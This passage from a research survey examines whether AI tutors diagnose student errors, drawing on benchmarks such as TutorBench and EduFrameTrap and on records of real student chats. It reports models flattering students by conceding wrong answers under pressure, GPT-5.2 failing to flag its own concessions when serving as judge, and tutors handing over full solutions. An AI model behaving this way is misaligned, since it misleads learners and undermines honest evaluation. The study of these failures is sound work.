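It scores replies with a small reward model, which Macina and colleagues trained on pairs of tutor replies. In each pair, the better reply asked a guiding question or had more of the qualities that teachers look for, while the worse one had fewer or gave away part of the solution. They tested the model on 482 pairs, each made up of a novice tutor's reply and an expert teacher's rewrite of it, and it scored the rewrite higher 84% of the time. General chat models judging the same pairs chose the rewrite less than 70% of the time. Reward models built for ordinary chat did only slightly better than chance, which supports the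 suspicion that ordinary ratings don't measure teaching.

But the reward model mainly measures the style of a reply. It learned to score questions and hints above solutions, but not to check whether a question suits the error. For the pupil who wrote 45, "What is 12 − 7?" might well score higher than a human teacher's reply, even though both kinds of pupil can answer it correctly.

With the detailed prompt, GPT-4o's replies beat the teacher's 82% of the time, up from 50%, so its manner was largely a default that instructions could change. Clearer instructions similarly reduced over-help in TutorMoments. But GPT-4o found the first mistake in only 37% of solutions, so even when a prompt gets it to ask questions like a teacher, it may ask about the wrong step.

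Macina and colleagues also describe a trade-off between solving and teaching. Qwen2.5-Math solves 88% of problems, but its replies are better than the teacher's only 6% of the time. SocraticLM, which was trained from it to tutor, gives better replies than the teacher 39% of the time, but it solves only 73% of problems and is much worse at recognising wrong solutions. The trade-off is clear in this pair but not across all the models in the table. Llama's 3B and 70B models write replies of about the same quality, though the larger one solves far more problems, and LearnLM does well at both solving and teaching.

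*Measuring Whether LLM Tutors Teach or Solve* (Yao, Zheng and Li, 2026), a later analysis of the benchmark's public leaderboard, gives similar evidence. It combined each model's scores into one figure for solving and one for teaching. Across eight models, the correlation between the two was 0.42, so better solvers tended to be somewhat better teachers. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9, a range too wide to establish a trade-off or rule one out. Still, several models changed places noticeably when ranked by teaching instead of solving.

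*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) introduced MRBench, which contains 192 maths conversations. People rated the tutors' replies on eight qualities, including whether a reply recognises the mistake, points to where it is, offers guidance and gives away the answer. GPT-4 recognised most mistakes but often gave away the answer, which seems to come more from a tendency to give answers than from an inability to spot mistakes.

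The BEA 2025 shared task, a competition at a workshop on language technology for education, used the same kind of data to test whether programs could replace the raters. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with people, the best entry scored about 72 for judging whether a reply identified the mistake, and about 58 for judging whether it gave good guidance. The second score is a reason for some caution about automatic judgements of guidance. Neither score measures how well AI tutors diagnose errors, because the entrants assessed tutors' replies, not pupils' work.

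In the logic study, two of the researchers also rated the models' feedback on 100 steps in each condition. The feedback scored lowest on identifying the specific error and on telling the student what to do next. In one case, a student applied a rule that didn't fit, and the model congratulated them on identifying the rule. Yasir and colleagues had instructed the models to acknowledge correct reasoning before addressing errors, so the prompt may have encouraged some of this praise. *Discerning Minds or Generic Tutors?* (2025) includes examples of models giving much the same reply to students with different levels of understanding.

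### When asking a question costs marks

*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025), a larger test from the data company Scale AI, has 1,490 examples in six high-school science and maths subjects. More than half include images, such as photographs of a student's work. The model has to clear up a student's confusion about an explanation, assess a wrong solution, or give a hint to a student who is partway through a problem.

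Subject experts wrote 3 to 39 pass-or-fail criteria for each example, based on what they considered an ideal reply. Important criteria are worth five points and the rest one, and a serious fault, such as revealing the answer when the student needed a hint, can subtract five. Claude Sonnet 4, which marks the replies, agreed with human experts 78% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another.

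In the original results, no model scored above 56%. The ten best models met, on average, 53% of the criteria about pointing out a student's incorrect steps and 33% of those about giving examples or analogies. These figures don't measure how often models miss errors in general, because the researchers left out examples that most models handled well. They tried each example on five leading models and kept it only if at least three scored below 50%.

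The scoring also penalizes a tutor that asks before it explains. ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed to guide students through a problem, scored 47%, compared with 55% for GPT-5 without it. Study mode often gave part of an explanation and ended with a question, and the test stops before the student can answer. Srinivasa and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't suit such replies. But study mode also did worse when its replies were complete, and in one example it called a faulty solution solid while GPT-5 found the error.

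A tutor asked about 52 − 17 = 45 would face the same problem. If the expert's ideal reply named one of the two subtraction errors, a model would get the marks for guessing that error but not for asking the learner to solve 54 − 28. Training a tutor to raise its TutorBench score could therefore discourage it from asking the question that would show which error the learner made.

### Mistakes in feedback on a real exam

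Most of these tests rely on simulated students or expert-written examples. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined feedback that 70 real students received on a practice statistics exam at the University of Munich. GPT-4 wrote the feedback and was given the correct solutions and marking guidelines, so it didn't have to solve the problems itself.

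The researchers read all 2,389 pieces of feedback and found errors in 167, or 7%. The model was least reliable for the students who most needed help, making errors in about 11% of its feedback on wrong answers (137 pieces) and 3% of its feedback on right ones (30 pieces).

Many of GPT-4's errors came from misreading the question. In one exercise, it used a table from an earlier part of the exam, which produced 34 faulty replies. In another, a variable recorded only whether a household had children, but GPT-4 treated it as the number of children in 30 replies. In ten cases, it marked a regression coefficient of 0.3021 euros as wrong because the sample solution gave 30 cents. Students could probably spot that mistake, but they would be less likely to notice a fluent explanation that confuses ordinal data, which have an order, with nominal data, which don't.

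The researchers counted false or misleading statements as errors, so the 7% error rate doesn't measure diagnosis either. Feedback that correctly explained the standard method but missed what the student had misunderstood would count as error-free. On the four questions they analysed more closely, 97% of the feedback explained why the answer was right or wrong, and 21% offered students ways to check and manage their own work. Of the students surveyed afterwards, 93% rated the feedback as useful.

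Errors add up over a conversation. In *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig et al., 2025), evaluators played students and asked several ChatGPT models for help with college algebra. They rated 90% of the conversations as good tutoring, but only 57% contained no mistakes. When the same models only had to solve the problems, they got 85.5% of the final answers right. The gap between 85.5% and 57% is smaller than it seems, because a single mistake keeps a whole conversation from counting as error-free. If a tutor sends ten messages per conversation and each has a 94.5% chance of being correct, about 57% of its conversations will be free of errors.

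### Scores in late 2026

The GPT-4 version used in the Munich exam dates from 2023, and most of the models in these studies are at least a year old. Newer models score considerably higher on tutoring replies, but there is much less evidence that they are better at finding errors.

Fairly small models trained as tutors now write some of the highest-scoring replies on *MathTutorBench*. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina and colleagues report that their 27-billion-parameter tutor scored higher than any other tutor they tested, including frontier models. In *OmniEdu*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that a model of the same size beat the human teacher's reply 79% of the time. That model's training data included thousands of examples from sets named after *MathTutorBench* and TutorBench. The researchers removed any examples that overlapped with the tests, but the model could still have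 learned the style of reply that scores well on them.

The clearest comparison comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sherpa*, who tested the same 8-billion-parameter model before and after training it to tutor simulated students. These are its *MathTutorBench* scores:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 92.1% | 93.2% |
| Judges the solution | 70.6% | 73.5% |
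| Finds the first mistake | 37.1% | 30.3% |
| Average for tutoring replies | 52.5% | 79.2% |

The model kept its ability to solve problems, so a model can learn to tutor without losing its ability in maths. But it became worse at finding the first mistake, even though one of its simulated students in training had accepted only replies that identified a specific problem in the student's latest attempt. Another method of training tutors, applied to the same model, lowered the score for finding mistakes to 18.7%. Someone who saw only the replies would think both methods had produced a better teacher.

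In late November 2026, Meta's Muse Spark led Scale Labs' *TutorBench* ranking with 68.6%, ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.6%. Anthropic's models had improved, from 49.7% for Claude Opus 4 to 53.7% for Opus 4.6, but some newer models from Google and OpenAI scored lower than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.0%, compared with 55.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.2 scored 53.5%, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5. Better problem-solving evidently doesn't always raise the score, though a model that had learned to ask before explaining would also lose marks on this benchmark.

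The ranking includes none of the leading models of late 2026, and the *MathTutorBench* scores for finding mistakes come from older or much smaller models. The strongest current models may well be able to find the faulty line in almost any written school solution. But that ability wouldn't show whether they ask the learner for more information when the working isn't enough to identify the cause of the error, as with 45.

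## Whether models agree with students who are wrong

A tutor that has found an error may still back down when the student disagrees. If a pupil insists that 52 − 17 is 45, a sycophantic tutor tends to agree. Researchers test for this by having simulated students suggest wrong answers, argue with corrections or doubt correct work. Models give way in under 2% to more than half of cases, depending on the model, the kind of pressure and how much the model can write before it answers.

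### A wrong answer in the question

In the simplest test, the student's question contains the wrong answer. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions in 57 subjects. In one version, the student just asked for the right answer. In the others, the student first asked about one option ("Is it distance decay?") or hesitated between two.

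With no suggestion, GPT-4.1 nano got 68% of the questions right, the lowest score of the five models. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned only wrong ones, so the gap between the two cases could reach about 30 points. For GPT-4o, which got 84% right with no suggestion, the gap was about 8 points. Arvin worries that such tools will speed up students who already know the material and mislead those who don't.

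Arvin also counted how often a suggestion changed the answer that each model had given without one:

| Model | Changed to an option the student mentioned | Changed to another option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 18.8% | 2.8% |

These figures appear to combine right and wrong suggestions, so some of the changes were improvements. Smaller models changed their answers more, but a newer model wasn't necessarily steadier. GPT-4.1 was as accurate as GPT-4o when the student suggested nothing, yet it switched to the student's option more often.

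Larger models may give a student's opinion no less weight than smaller models do. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a model changes its answer only when the suggestion outweighs how firmly it held that answer. A large model could therefore change its answers less often just because it knows more of them. If so, it would be easier to sway on questions it finds hard.

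Arvin told the models to reply with a single letter, which left them no room to work through the problem and may have made them easier to sway. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the length of the reply determines whether a challenge makes a model sycophantic or leads it to correct itself. When a model could reason first, even a challenge that contained no information usefully prompted it to check its answer.

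Real students often give reasons for their wrong answers too. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added a wrong answer and a justification for it to probability problems, and every model it tested did worse. Some of the strongest, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, were highly vulnerable to the wrong answer when the justification was a mistaken solution that one of the models had produced earlier. How well a model solved the problems was only weakly related to how well it resisted the wrong answer.

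### Arguing with a correction

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tests AI tutors after they have had a chance to correct the student. Its benchmark, EduFrameTrap, has 360 traps in six subjects, from mathematics to economics. Each trap pairs a misconception with the correct account and with an advanced setting in which the misconception might sound true. One language model wrote the traps and another checked them. In each test, a simulated student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and only the tutor's second reply is scored.

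The student pushes back in one of three ways. In one example, a student says the solution of x² = 9 is x = 3, leaving out −3. When corrected, the student brings up complex analysis, where mathematicians may choose a single root, and GPT-5.2 agrees that x = 3 is correct in that setting. In another, a student says that, according to their notes, a minimum wage has no effect on employment, and GPT-5.2 replies that this is therefore the correct answer for their course. In the third, a student who thinks cells need oxygen only for breathing begs the tutor not to tell them again that they are wrong.

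| Pressure | What the student does | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of context | Mentions an advanced setting where the claim might hold | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | Cites notes or exam preparation | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Saving face | Asks the tutor not to say they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

The two models gave way at almost the same rate, in about 14% of 4,529 replies overall. GPT-5.2 yielded most to distress and Claude to jargon, so a school choosing between them would face different risks. The student's apparent confidence made little difference to GPT-5.2. Claude accepted a change of context 27% of the time when the student had been tentative, compared with 12% and 14% when the student sounded surer.

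Some of these pressures give a tutor better reasons to reconsider than others. A claim may be true in the advanced setting, and the tutor then has to say so while still giving the student the right answer for their own course. Notes may follow a teacher's simplified convention, or the student may have copied them wrongly. A plea not to feel stupid contains no information about the subject, so giving in to it is the clearest case of sycophancy.

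There is also no fixed ranking of which pressure works best. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, simply stating the wrong answer swayed models most, 58% of the time on average. Appeals to authority worked 45% of the time, and appeals to what other people think worked 40% of the time.

### How the judges disagreed

The 14% figure depends heavily on who decides what counts as giving way. Kasneci and Kasneci used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both tutors and judges, and the two judges disagreed on 530 replies, or 11.7%. The researchers then reviewed these cases themselves and found sycophancy in 520. GPT-5.2 had flagged none of its own replies. It accepted the concession about x² = 9 as encouraging higher-level thinking, while Claude flagged the tutor for abandoning its correction.

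Of the roughly 640 replies finally counted as sycophantic, both models had flagged only about 110. Counting just those would give a rate of about 2.4%. However, the researchers also rechecked 98 replies that both models had judged not sycophantic, and decided that 10 of them were. If the same share of all such replies were sycophantic, the overall rate would be about 23%. The researchers may well be better judges than the models, but they are also arguing that tutors need such tests.

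Better judges may not remove the problem. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that the same polite wording can be good support in one conversation and leave a false belief unchallenged in another. For example, a tutor that says "I can see why you'd think that" concedes quite a lot unless it goes on to explain the mistake.

The traps were also designed to get the tutor to agree with mistakes, so the rate doesn't measure how often AI tutors tell real students that their wrong answers are right. Kasneci and Kasneci say this, and add that they have not shown any effect on learning.

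### Doubting work that is right

*Educational Sycophancy in Multi-Turn Student Interactions with Large Language Models* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, tested eleven models on simulated school maths conversations built from real and synthetic student reasoning. After a model had given a correct answer, an appeal to authority was especially likely to make it switch, while an argument about the maths did the least harm. But when the models had to assess a student's reasoning, they were most vulnerable to students who doubted their own correct work, and diagnosed misconceptions that those students didn't have.

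This kind of sycophancy is easy to mistake for good tutoring. Suppose a pupil correctly works out that 54 − 28 is 26, then says, "I think I messed up the borrowing." A tutor that agrees will look for a fault in the borrowing and may describe one convincingly. The reply would name a specific misconception, which is what people want from a tutor that diagnoses errors, but the pupil would come away less sure of a method that works.

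Models can find misconceptions that aren't there, even when the pupil expresses no doubt. *The Correct Answer Trap* used 20,964 real responses from the maths platform Eedi to test whether programs could spot faulty reasoning behind right answers. A reasoning model found 84% of the real cases, but such cases are so rare that its false alarms would outnumber them by about eight to one in ordinary use. A pupil's doubt would add to these false alarms.

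The newest models do well on one version of this test. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), published in October, covers statics, the part of engineering that deals with forces in structures such as bridges. Each model saw a correct solution along with a question from the student asserting that it was wrong. The table compares how often models solved the problems themselves with how often they confirmed the student's correct work:

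| Model | Solved the problem | Confirmed the correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

The comparison helps separate sycophancy from ignorance. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve nearly all the problems but rejected more than a fifth of the correct solutions when the student doubted them. Google's models improved quickly, from 70.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 89.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 98.5% for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.1 confirmed correct work more often than it solved the problems, perhaps because seeing a solution helped.

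These results don't show that the new models would contradict a student whose work was wrong, because a model that approved of every tidy-looking solution would also score well. EduFrameTrap does test this, but its published results cover only GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Pressing for the answer

Some students care more about getting the answer than about being right. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models and GPT-5 mini on maths, physics and chemistry, using 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns. The simulated students become more insistent during a conversation. In one about the price of socks, the student first asks for an explanation, later says "Just tell me the answer, please", and finally asks the tutor to do the whole problem.

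The study's best-known result is that "pedagogical" failures rose from 17.7% of single replies to 77.8% of conversations. These failures are only one of the benchmark's 11 kinds of harm, and they concern the relationship between student and tutor. A tutor fails if it presents itself as unquestionably right, takes decisions away from the learner or encourages emotional attachment. Giving away a full solution mostly falls under other kinds of harm, for which failure rates were already high in single replies. Averaged over all 11 kinds, harm rose by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject.

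Part of the larger rise may come from the tutor having more chances to fail, because a conversation counts as a failure if the tutor meets the definition at any point. If every reply had the same independent 17.7% chance of failing, 62% of five-turn conversations and 79% of eight-turn ones would contain a failure. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make this effect smaller. The judges were three language models voting by majority, and their instructions for conversations also mentioned a lack of hints or open-ended questions, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing.

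Hazra and colleagues also scripted the students' messages in advance with a language model, so a student would demand the answer even if the tutor had just given a perfect hint. The benchmark therefore tests whether a tutor can hold out against a student who won't cooperate, and is weaker evidence of how it would do with one who responds to help.

One kind of harm, misleading or invented content, fell instead, from 60.5% of single replies to 11.9% of conversations, even though a longer exchange gives a tutor more chances to say something false. The questions differed between the two formats, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Still, the models seem to have done more of the student's work without becoming less accurate, which is a different problem from agreeing with a student who says 52 − 17 is 45.

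### What agreement does to novices

Tests with simulated students can't show whether a sycophantic tutor harms anyone. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) examined this with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to fix two machine-learning programs that each contained four planted errors. They worked on each program for 10 to 15 minutes, with a different chatbot each time. The researchers varied the order of the chatbots and which program each was paired with.

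Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. In both, another model first listed any misconceptions the student's message seemed to contain. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to validate those misconceptions, while the other had no extra instructions and tended to correct them.

With the less sycophantic chatbot, students closed an average of 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and a fully repaired program's score. With the sycophantic chatbot, they closed 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely among students, but the difference between the chatbots was significant.

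Students asked the two chatbots a similar number of questions based on misconceptions and relied on their advice to a similar degree, but the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more often unhelpful. One student asked it a question based on a misconception and received code unrelated to the real errors. The student then spent several turns trying to get the code to run, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

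The effect on what students believed was weaker. Before and after using each chatbot, they rated how sure they were that 12 statements about the program were true or false. With the less sycophantic chatbot, their confidence shifted towards the correct answers, including on statements they had originally got wrong. With the sycophantic one, it did not shift significantly. But the share of statements they judged correctly rose by 9 percentage points with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5 with the sycophantic one, which was not a significant difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a chatbot's agreement harms students' work on the immediate task than that it teaches them false beliefs.

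When the researchers asked about differences between the chatbots, only seven students described anything resembling sycophancy. Twelve saw no difference, and five mentioned things like formatting or depth of explanation. Some students who noticed a difference attributed it to how they had asked their questions. On average, students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, so a company relying on such ratings would have had little reason to withdraw the worse one.

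Bo and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the contrast. They gave the system the solutions so that it could recognise misconceptions, and encouraged students to begin with a theory about what was wrong, which gave the chatbots something to agree with. They did not test what the students could later do on their own. It is encouraging for diagnosis, though, that once the first model had listed the student's misconceptions, GPT-4.1 tended to correct them without being told to.

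### Is over-explanation a form of sycophancy?

A tutor that accepts 45 as the answer to 52 − 17 and one that works through the whole problem both spare the pupil some effort or discomfort. Both give users what they want in the moment, which on one view is the same fault. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes a broad definition that fits this view, in which the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra describes sycophants as people who try to "make you short-term happy or satisfy the letter of your instructions", whatever happens later. In *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That’s Bad for Students*, Sparks (2026) reports that Pranav Khadpe, who has studied chatbots' advice on personal conflicts, similarly likened an agreeable chatbot to an instructor who gives you the answer whenever you get stuck.

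SafeTutors offers some support for this. In its conversations, the student asks for the solution more and more insistently, and the models tend to take over solving the problem. The sycophantic chatbot's reply to the student who received useless code also offers some support, since it validated a mistaken idea and provided the code for it at the same time.

But a tutor can be firm about an error and still lecture. Hazra and colleagues give the example of a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 who asks, "Is x = 2?" The tutor replies that x is 5 and sets out every step. It has contradicted the student but left them nothing to do. A better tutor would ask the student to put 2 into the equation and see what they get.

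A model can also agree without explaining anything. Arvin's models accepted wrong suggestions in one-letter replies. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) similarly notes that an assistant can be sycophantic in a single sentence, or repeat itself while rejecting a false claim.

Sycophancy and over-explanation also tend to appear at different moments. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) describes AI sycophancy as mostly reactive, because a model needs evidence of what the user thinks or feels before it can agree. Over-explanation doesn't require this evidence, and in the INT-BENCH experiments, GPT-5.2 often stepped in before there was any claim to agree with.

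*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separated two behaviours that are usually called sycophantic, agreeing with a false claim and praising the user, and concluded that sycophancy isn't a single behaviour. It counted agreement as sycophantic only when the model gave the right answer to a neutral version of the question. The study did not look at long explanations, but if agreement and praise are separate behaviours, there is less reason to assume that lecturing is linked to either.

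If one tendency produced both faults, models that agree more with students who are wrong should also over-help more. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in equally often in EduFrameTrap, but in TutorMoments, with the plain prompt, GPT 5.5 over-helped in 83% of moments and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 56%. This is only weak evidence against a shared tendency, because the two studies tested different model versions from just two companies. Measuring both faults in the same large set of models would be a much better test.

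On balance, unrequested explanations seem to be a separate fault from sycophancy. Giving in to "just tell me the answer" is closer to sycophancy, because the tutor yields to the student, though not on a question of fact. Unrequested explanations and sycophancy could still share a cause, since the ratings used to train Claude 2 may have encouraged both.

The distinction matters because fixing one problem could worsen the other. Limiting replies to a sentence or two would stop most lectures, but the findings in *Room to Reconsider* suggest that it could also make the tutor easier to talk out of a correct answer, unless the model can reason privately before replying. Training a tutor to stand firm could lead to more lectures. EduFrameTrap passes any reply that corrects the misconception, including one that explains the entire problem.

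## Records of students using AI tutors

Records of chats with AI tutors show that many real students ignore the tutor's questions, change the subject or demand the solution, whereas in most tests of these tutors the student answers whatever the tutor asks. Students also often ask for help without showing what they have tried, which leaves the tutor with no error to diagnose.

### Whether students follow the tutor's lead

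*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, by researchers at Imperial College London, compares benchmark conversations with real use across nine collections of chats. The paper gives the total as 9,490 chats, but the counts in its results add up to 9,098. The language model GPT-5-mini gave each exchange two scores.

The first score, from 1 to 5, measures how much the tutor scaffolds. A tutor gets 1 for stating the answer outright and 5 for asking a short question about the student's particular error that leaves all the thinking to the student.

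The second score, uptake, measures how far the student goes along with the tutor, from −1 to +1. Students who answer the tutor's question or try the step it suggests get +1. Those who reject its approach and insist on another get −1. In an example from the scoring instructions, a chatbot asks whether a student remembers how to compute one component of a gradient, and the student asks for the general formula instead. That scores −0.5, although the request is sensible. A student who just replies "I don't know" gets +1. Uptake therefore measures who is directing the conversation, and reveals little about how hard the student is thinking.

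| Collection | Tutor | Student | Scaffolding | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | Human | Simulated | 3.70 | 0.75 |
| *MathTutorBench* | Human | Mixed | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| QATD2k | Human | Real | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| PATS | Simulated | Simulated | 3.60 | 0.59 |
| CoMTA (Khan Academy) | Chatbot told to scaffold | Real | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| RECIPE4U (English writing) | Chatbot told to scaffold | Real | 2.43 | 0.36 |
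| StemChat (science and engineering) | Chatbot told to scaffold | Real | 2.86 | 0.30 |
| StudyChat (programming) | Ordinary chatbot | Real | 1.67 | −0.02 |
| MathsChat (university maths) | Ordinary chatbot | Real | 1.41 | −0.07 |

The first four collections are benchmarks, and the other five come from real use. CoMTA resembles a benchmark because its examples were picked to show students using the tutor well. RECIPE4U and StemChat are better evidence, and their uptake is about half the benchmark level or less. The near-zero scores for ordinary chatbots mean less than they seem to, because a chatbot that answers and stops gives the student nothing to take up, so the student has to decide what comes next.

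Simulated students are more obliging than real ones, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the real pupils in QATD2k scored 0.76 with human tutors. Those tutors started and directed the conversations, and the pupils were still at school. In StemChat and RECIPE4U, university students started the chats and could leave at any time. Any of these differences could matter as much as whether the tutor is human.

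Two people agreed with the model's uptake scores for 79% of the 282 chats they checked, but they saw its scores first, which makes agreement more likely. The researchers left out chats with only one exchange, so a student who asked for an answer, got it and left doesn't appear in the results.

The averages can also hide a tutor giving in, as in the StemChat conversation mentioned earlier, where the chatbot gave hints until the student demanded the answer. A tutor that scored 4 on five exchanges and 1 on the sixth, where it gave the student the solution, would still average 3.5, well above the StemChat mean.

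Among the chatbots told to scaffold, chats with more scaffolding tended to have more uptake (correlation 0.35). Better questions may engage students a little more. But a student who demands the answer can also lower both scores, so students may affect the tutor's behaviour as much as it affects theirs.

### Asking for help and asking for the answer

Researchers call help-seeking instrumental when students want just enough help to carry on, and executive when they want someone else to do the task. A pupil working on 52 − 17 might ask "I borrowed a ten, so what happens to the 5?" or "What's 52 − 17?" The wording doesn't always show which kind of help a pupil wants. A pupil who asks "Is it 45?" could be checking careful work or guessing until the tutor says yes.

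Students extracted answers from tutoring programs long before chatbots existed. *Help abuse*, a page from LearnLab, an American research centre on learning, describes students clicking through a program's hints too fast to read them, then copying the last one, which gives the exact step to take. It cites a 2006 study of a geometry tutor in which students abused hints on 36% of their actions, or 14% if a burst of rapid requests counts as one action.

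Baker, Corbett and colleagues called such behaviour "gaming the system" in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004). The term covers any systematic use of a program's feedback and help to get correct answers without working them out. They watched classes using tutoring software and found that gaming the system was more strongly associated with reduced learning than any other off-task behaviour. How often a student did it correlated with the final test score as closely as the student's prior knowledge did. A later paper, *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments*, reports that 10% to 40% of students do this at least sometimes, depending on the system.

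Gaming the tutor is linked to poor learning but may not cause it. Students may click for answers because they are lost, and learn little for the same reason. LearnLab adds that students typically study the last hint for some time before copying it, so a few may be using it as a worked example. A chatbot makes both gaming and studying the answer easier, because a student can skip the hints with one sentence.

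### How often students show their own work

A tutor can't diagnose an attempt it hasn't seen, but the large studies of student chats don't directly count how many requests contain one. The nearest figures come from StudyChat, which McNichols, Ikram and Lan (2025), in *The StudyChat Dataset*, collected from 203 students on a university course in artificial intelligence. The students could use a copy of ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o mini, however they liked for their programming assignments. A language model sorted their 16,851 messages by purpose:

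| Purpose of the message | Share |
|---|---|
| Ask about a general concept or tool | 31% |
| Have code or text written | 26% |
| Supply context, such as code, an error message or the assignment | 18% |
| Ask about the assignment, some code or its output | 17% |
| Have work checked | 4% |
| Have work edited | 2% |

Requests to check or edit work make up about 6% of messages, or 24% when combined with messages that supply context. The 24% figure is a rough estimate of how often students showed an attempt, because it includes assignment instructions and possibly code the chatbot wrote. It could also be too low, because questions about code may include the student's work, and an attempt pasted once stays visible for the rest of the chat.

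OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports a much higher figure. In its analysis of ChatGPT conversations in which people tested themselves, 58% included the learner's own attempt and 36% included a check for misconceptions. But people testing themselves are the most likely to make an attempt, and a whole conversation is more likely to contain one than a single message is. OpenAI acknowledges that its broader analysis of homework use doesn't establish how often students were practising productively and how often they wanted a quick answer.

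Students' requests also vary by subject. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), 309 people on a cybersecurity course sent an AI tutor 142,526 queries. More than a third of the queries were requests to check or fix something, and only 3.5% were outright requests for a solution. Students debugging a program usually have work to show the tutor, unlike students with a blank worksheet.

Sorting messages by type can also hide a student's attempt. In *How Do I ...?* (Neagu, Messer and colleagues, 2026), 11 language models and three people classified students' questions. One engineering student asked, "but why can't you use drag force to that shear stress", and suggested substituting the result. The raters disagreed on whether this was a question about procedure, cause or concept. None of those labels records that the student has stated a plan, which is what a tutor would most want to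 know.

Even when students only asked the chatbot to check something, it usually did more. Lee and Park rated the StudyChat replies on a scale where 3 means explaining an approach and 4 means giving a complete solution. Replies to requests for verification averaged 3.34, not far below the 3.72 for requests to write something. Of all replies, 0.3% were hints and 2% prompted the student to think or try. So students' requests don't fully account for how much the chatbot explained.

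After one of these rare prompts, the student's next message supplied context 34% of the time, compared with 14% after an explanation and 21% after a solution. There were only 288 such prompts, and the chatbot may have asked because the student had left something out. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes students who asked about an exercise without including it, perhaps assuming the chatbot already had it, so the chatbot had to ask for the details.

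A tutor that can see a student's written work has less need to ask for it. In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026), tutors with access to handwritten work asked learners to show their work in under 3% of messages, compared with 8% for a text-only tutor.

### Whether bypassing the tutor is a loss

The Imperial researchers argue that students who bypass a tutor's questions often have a legitimate goal that the tutor has no information about. A guiding question may help a student who has just got stuck but frustrate one who has been stuck for hours. A student who ignores the question and asks a different one may have a better idea of what they need.

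In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) analysed 500 conversations and concluded that teachers design these tutors for sustained dialogue, but students mainly use them to extract answers. They classed 92% of their StudyChat sample as answer-seeking, compared with 66.5% of conversations with tutors designed to guide students. In their view, a smooth exchange that ends in an answer gives students a false sense of understanding.

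Part of the disagreement is about what counts as seeking an answer. McNichols and colleagues also studied StudyChat and found that students mainly asked questions, most often about concepts. Asking how a Python function works is a question about a concept, but it could also count as seeking an answer. The two people who checked Kobler and colleagues' categories by hand agreed on the category for 59% of conversations.

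Kobler and colleagues also compared two tutors used at different times in the same biochemistry course. The first kept asking questions but gave answers when students pressed for them. The second asked only guiding questions until students showed they understood. Students' resistance to guidance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.16 with the first tutor and 0.33 with the second. The second tutor's strictness may explain the difference, but so may its timing, since it was used later in the semester and about 60% of its use fell in a single exam week.

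Instead of arguing with the tutor, some students switch to another chatbot. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), an experiment with AI teaching assistants for programming, 20 of 132 students said they had used another chatbot during the study. Most of them complained of inadequate guidance, and one described the Socratic version as "super rigid". The tutor's records can't show this, because a student who gets the full solution elsewhere looks the same in them as one who solved the problem and logged off.

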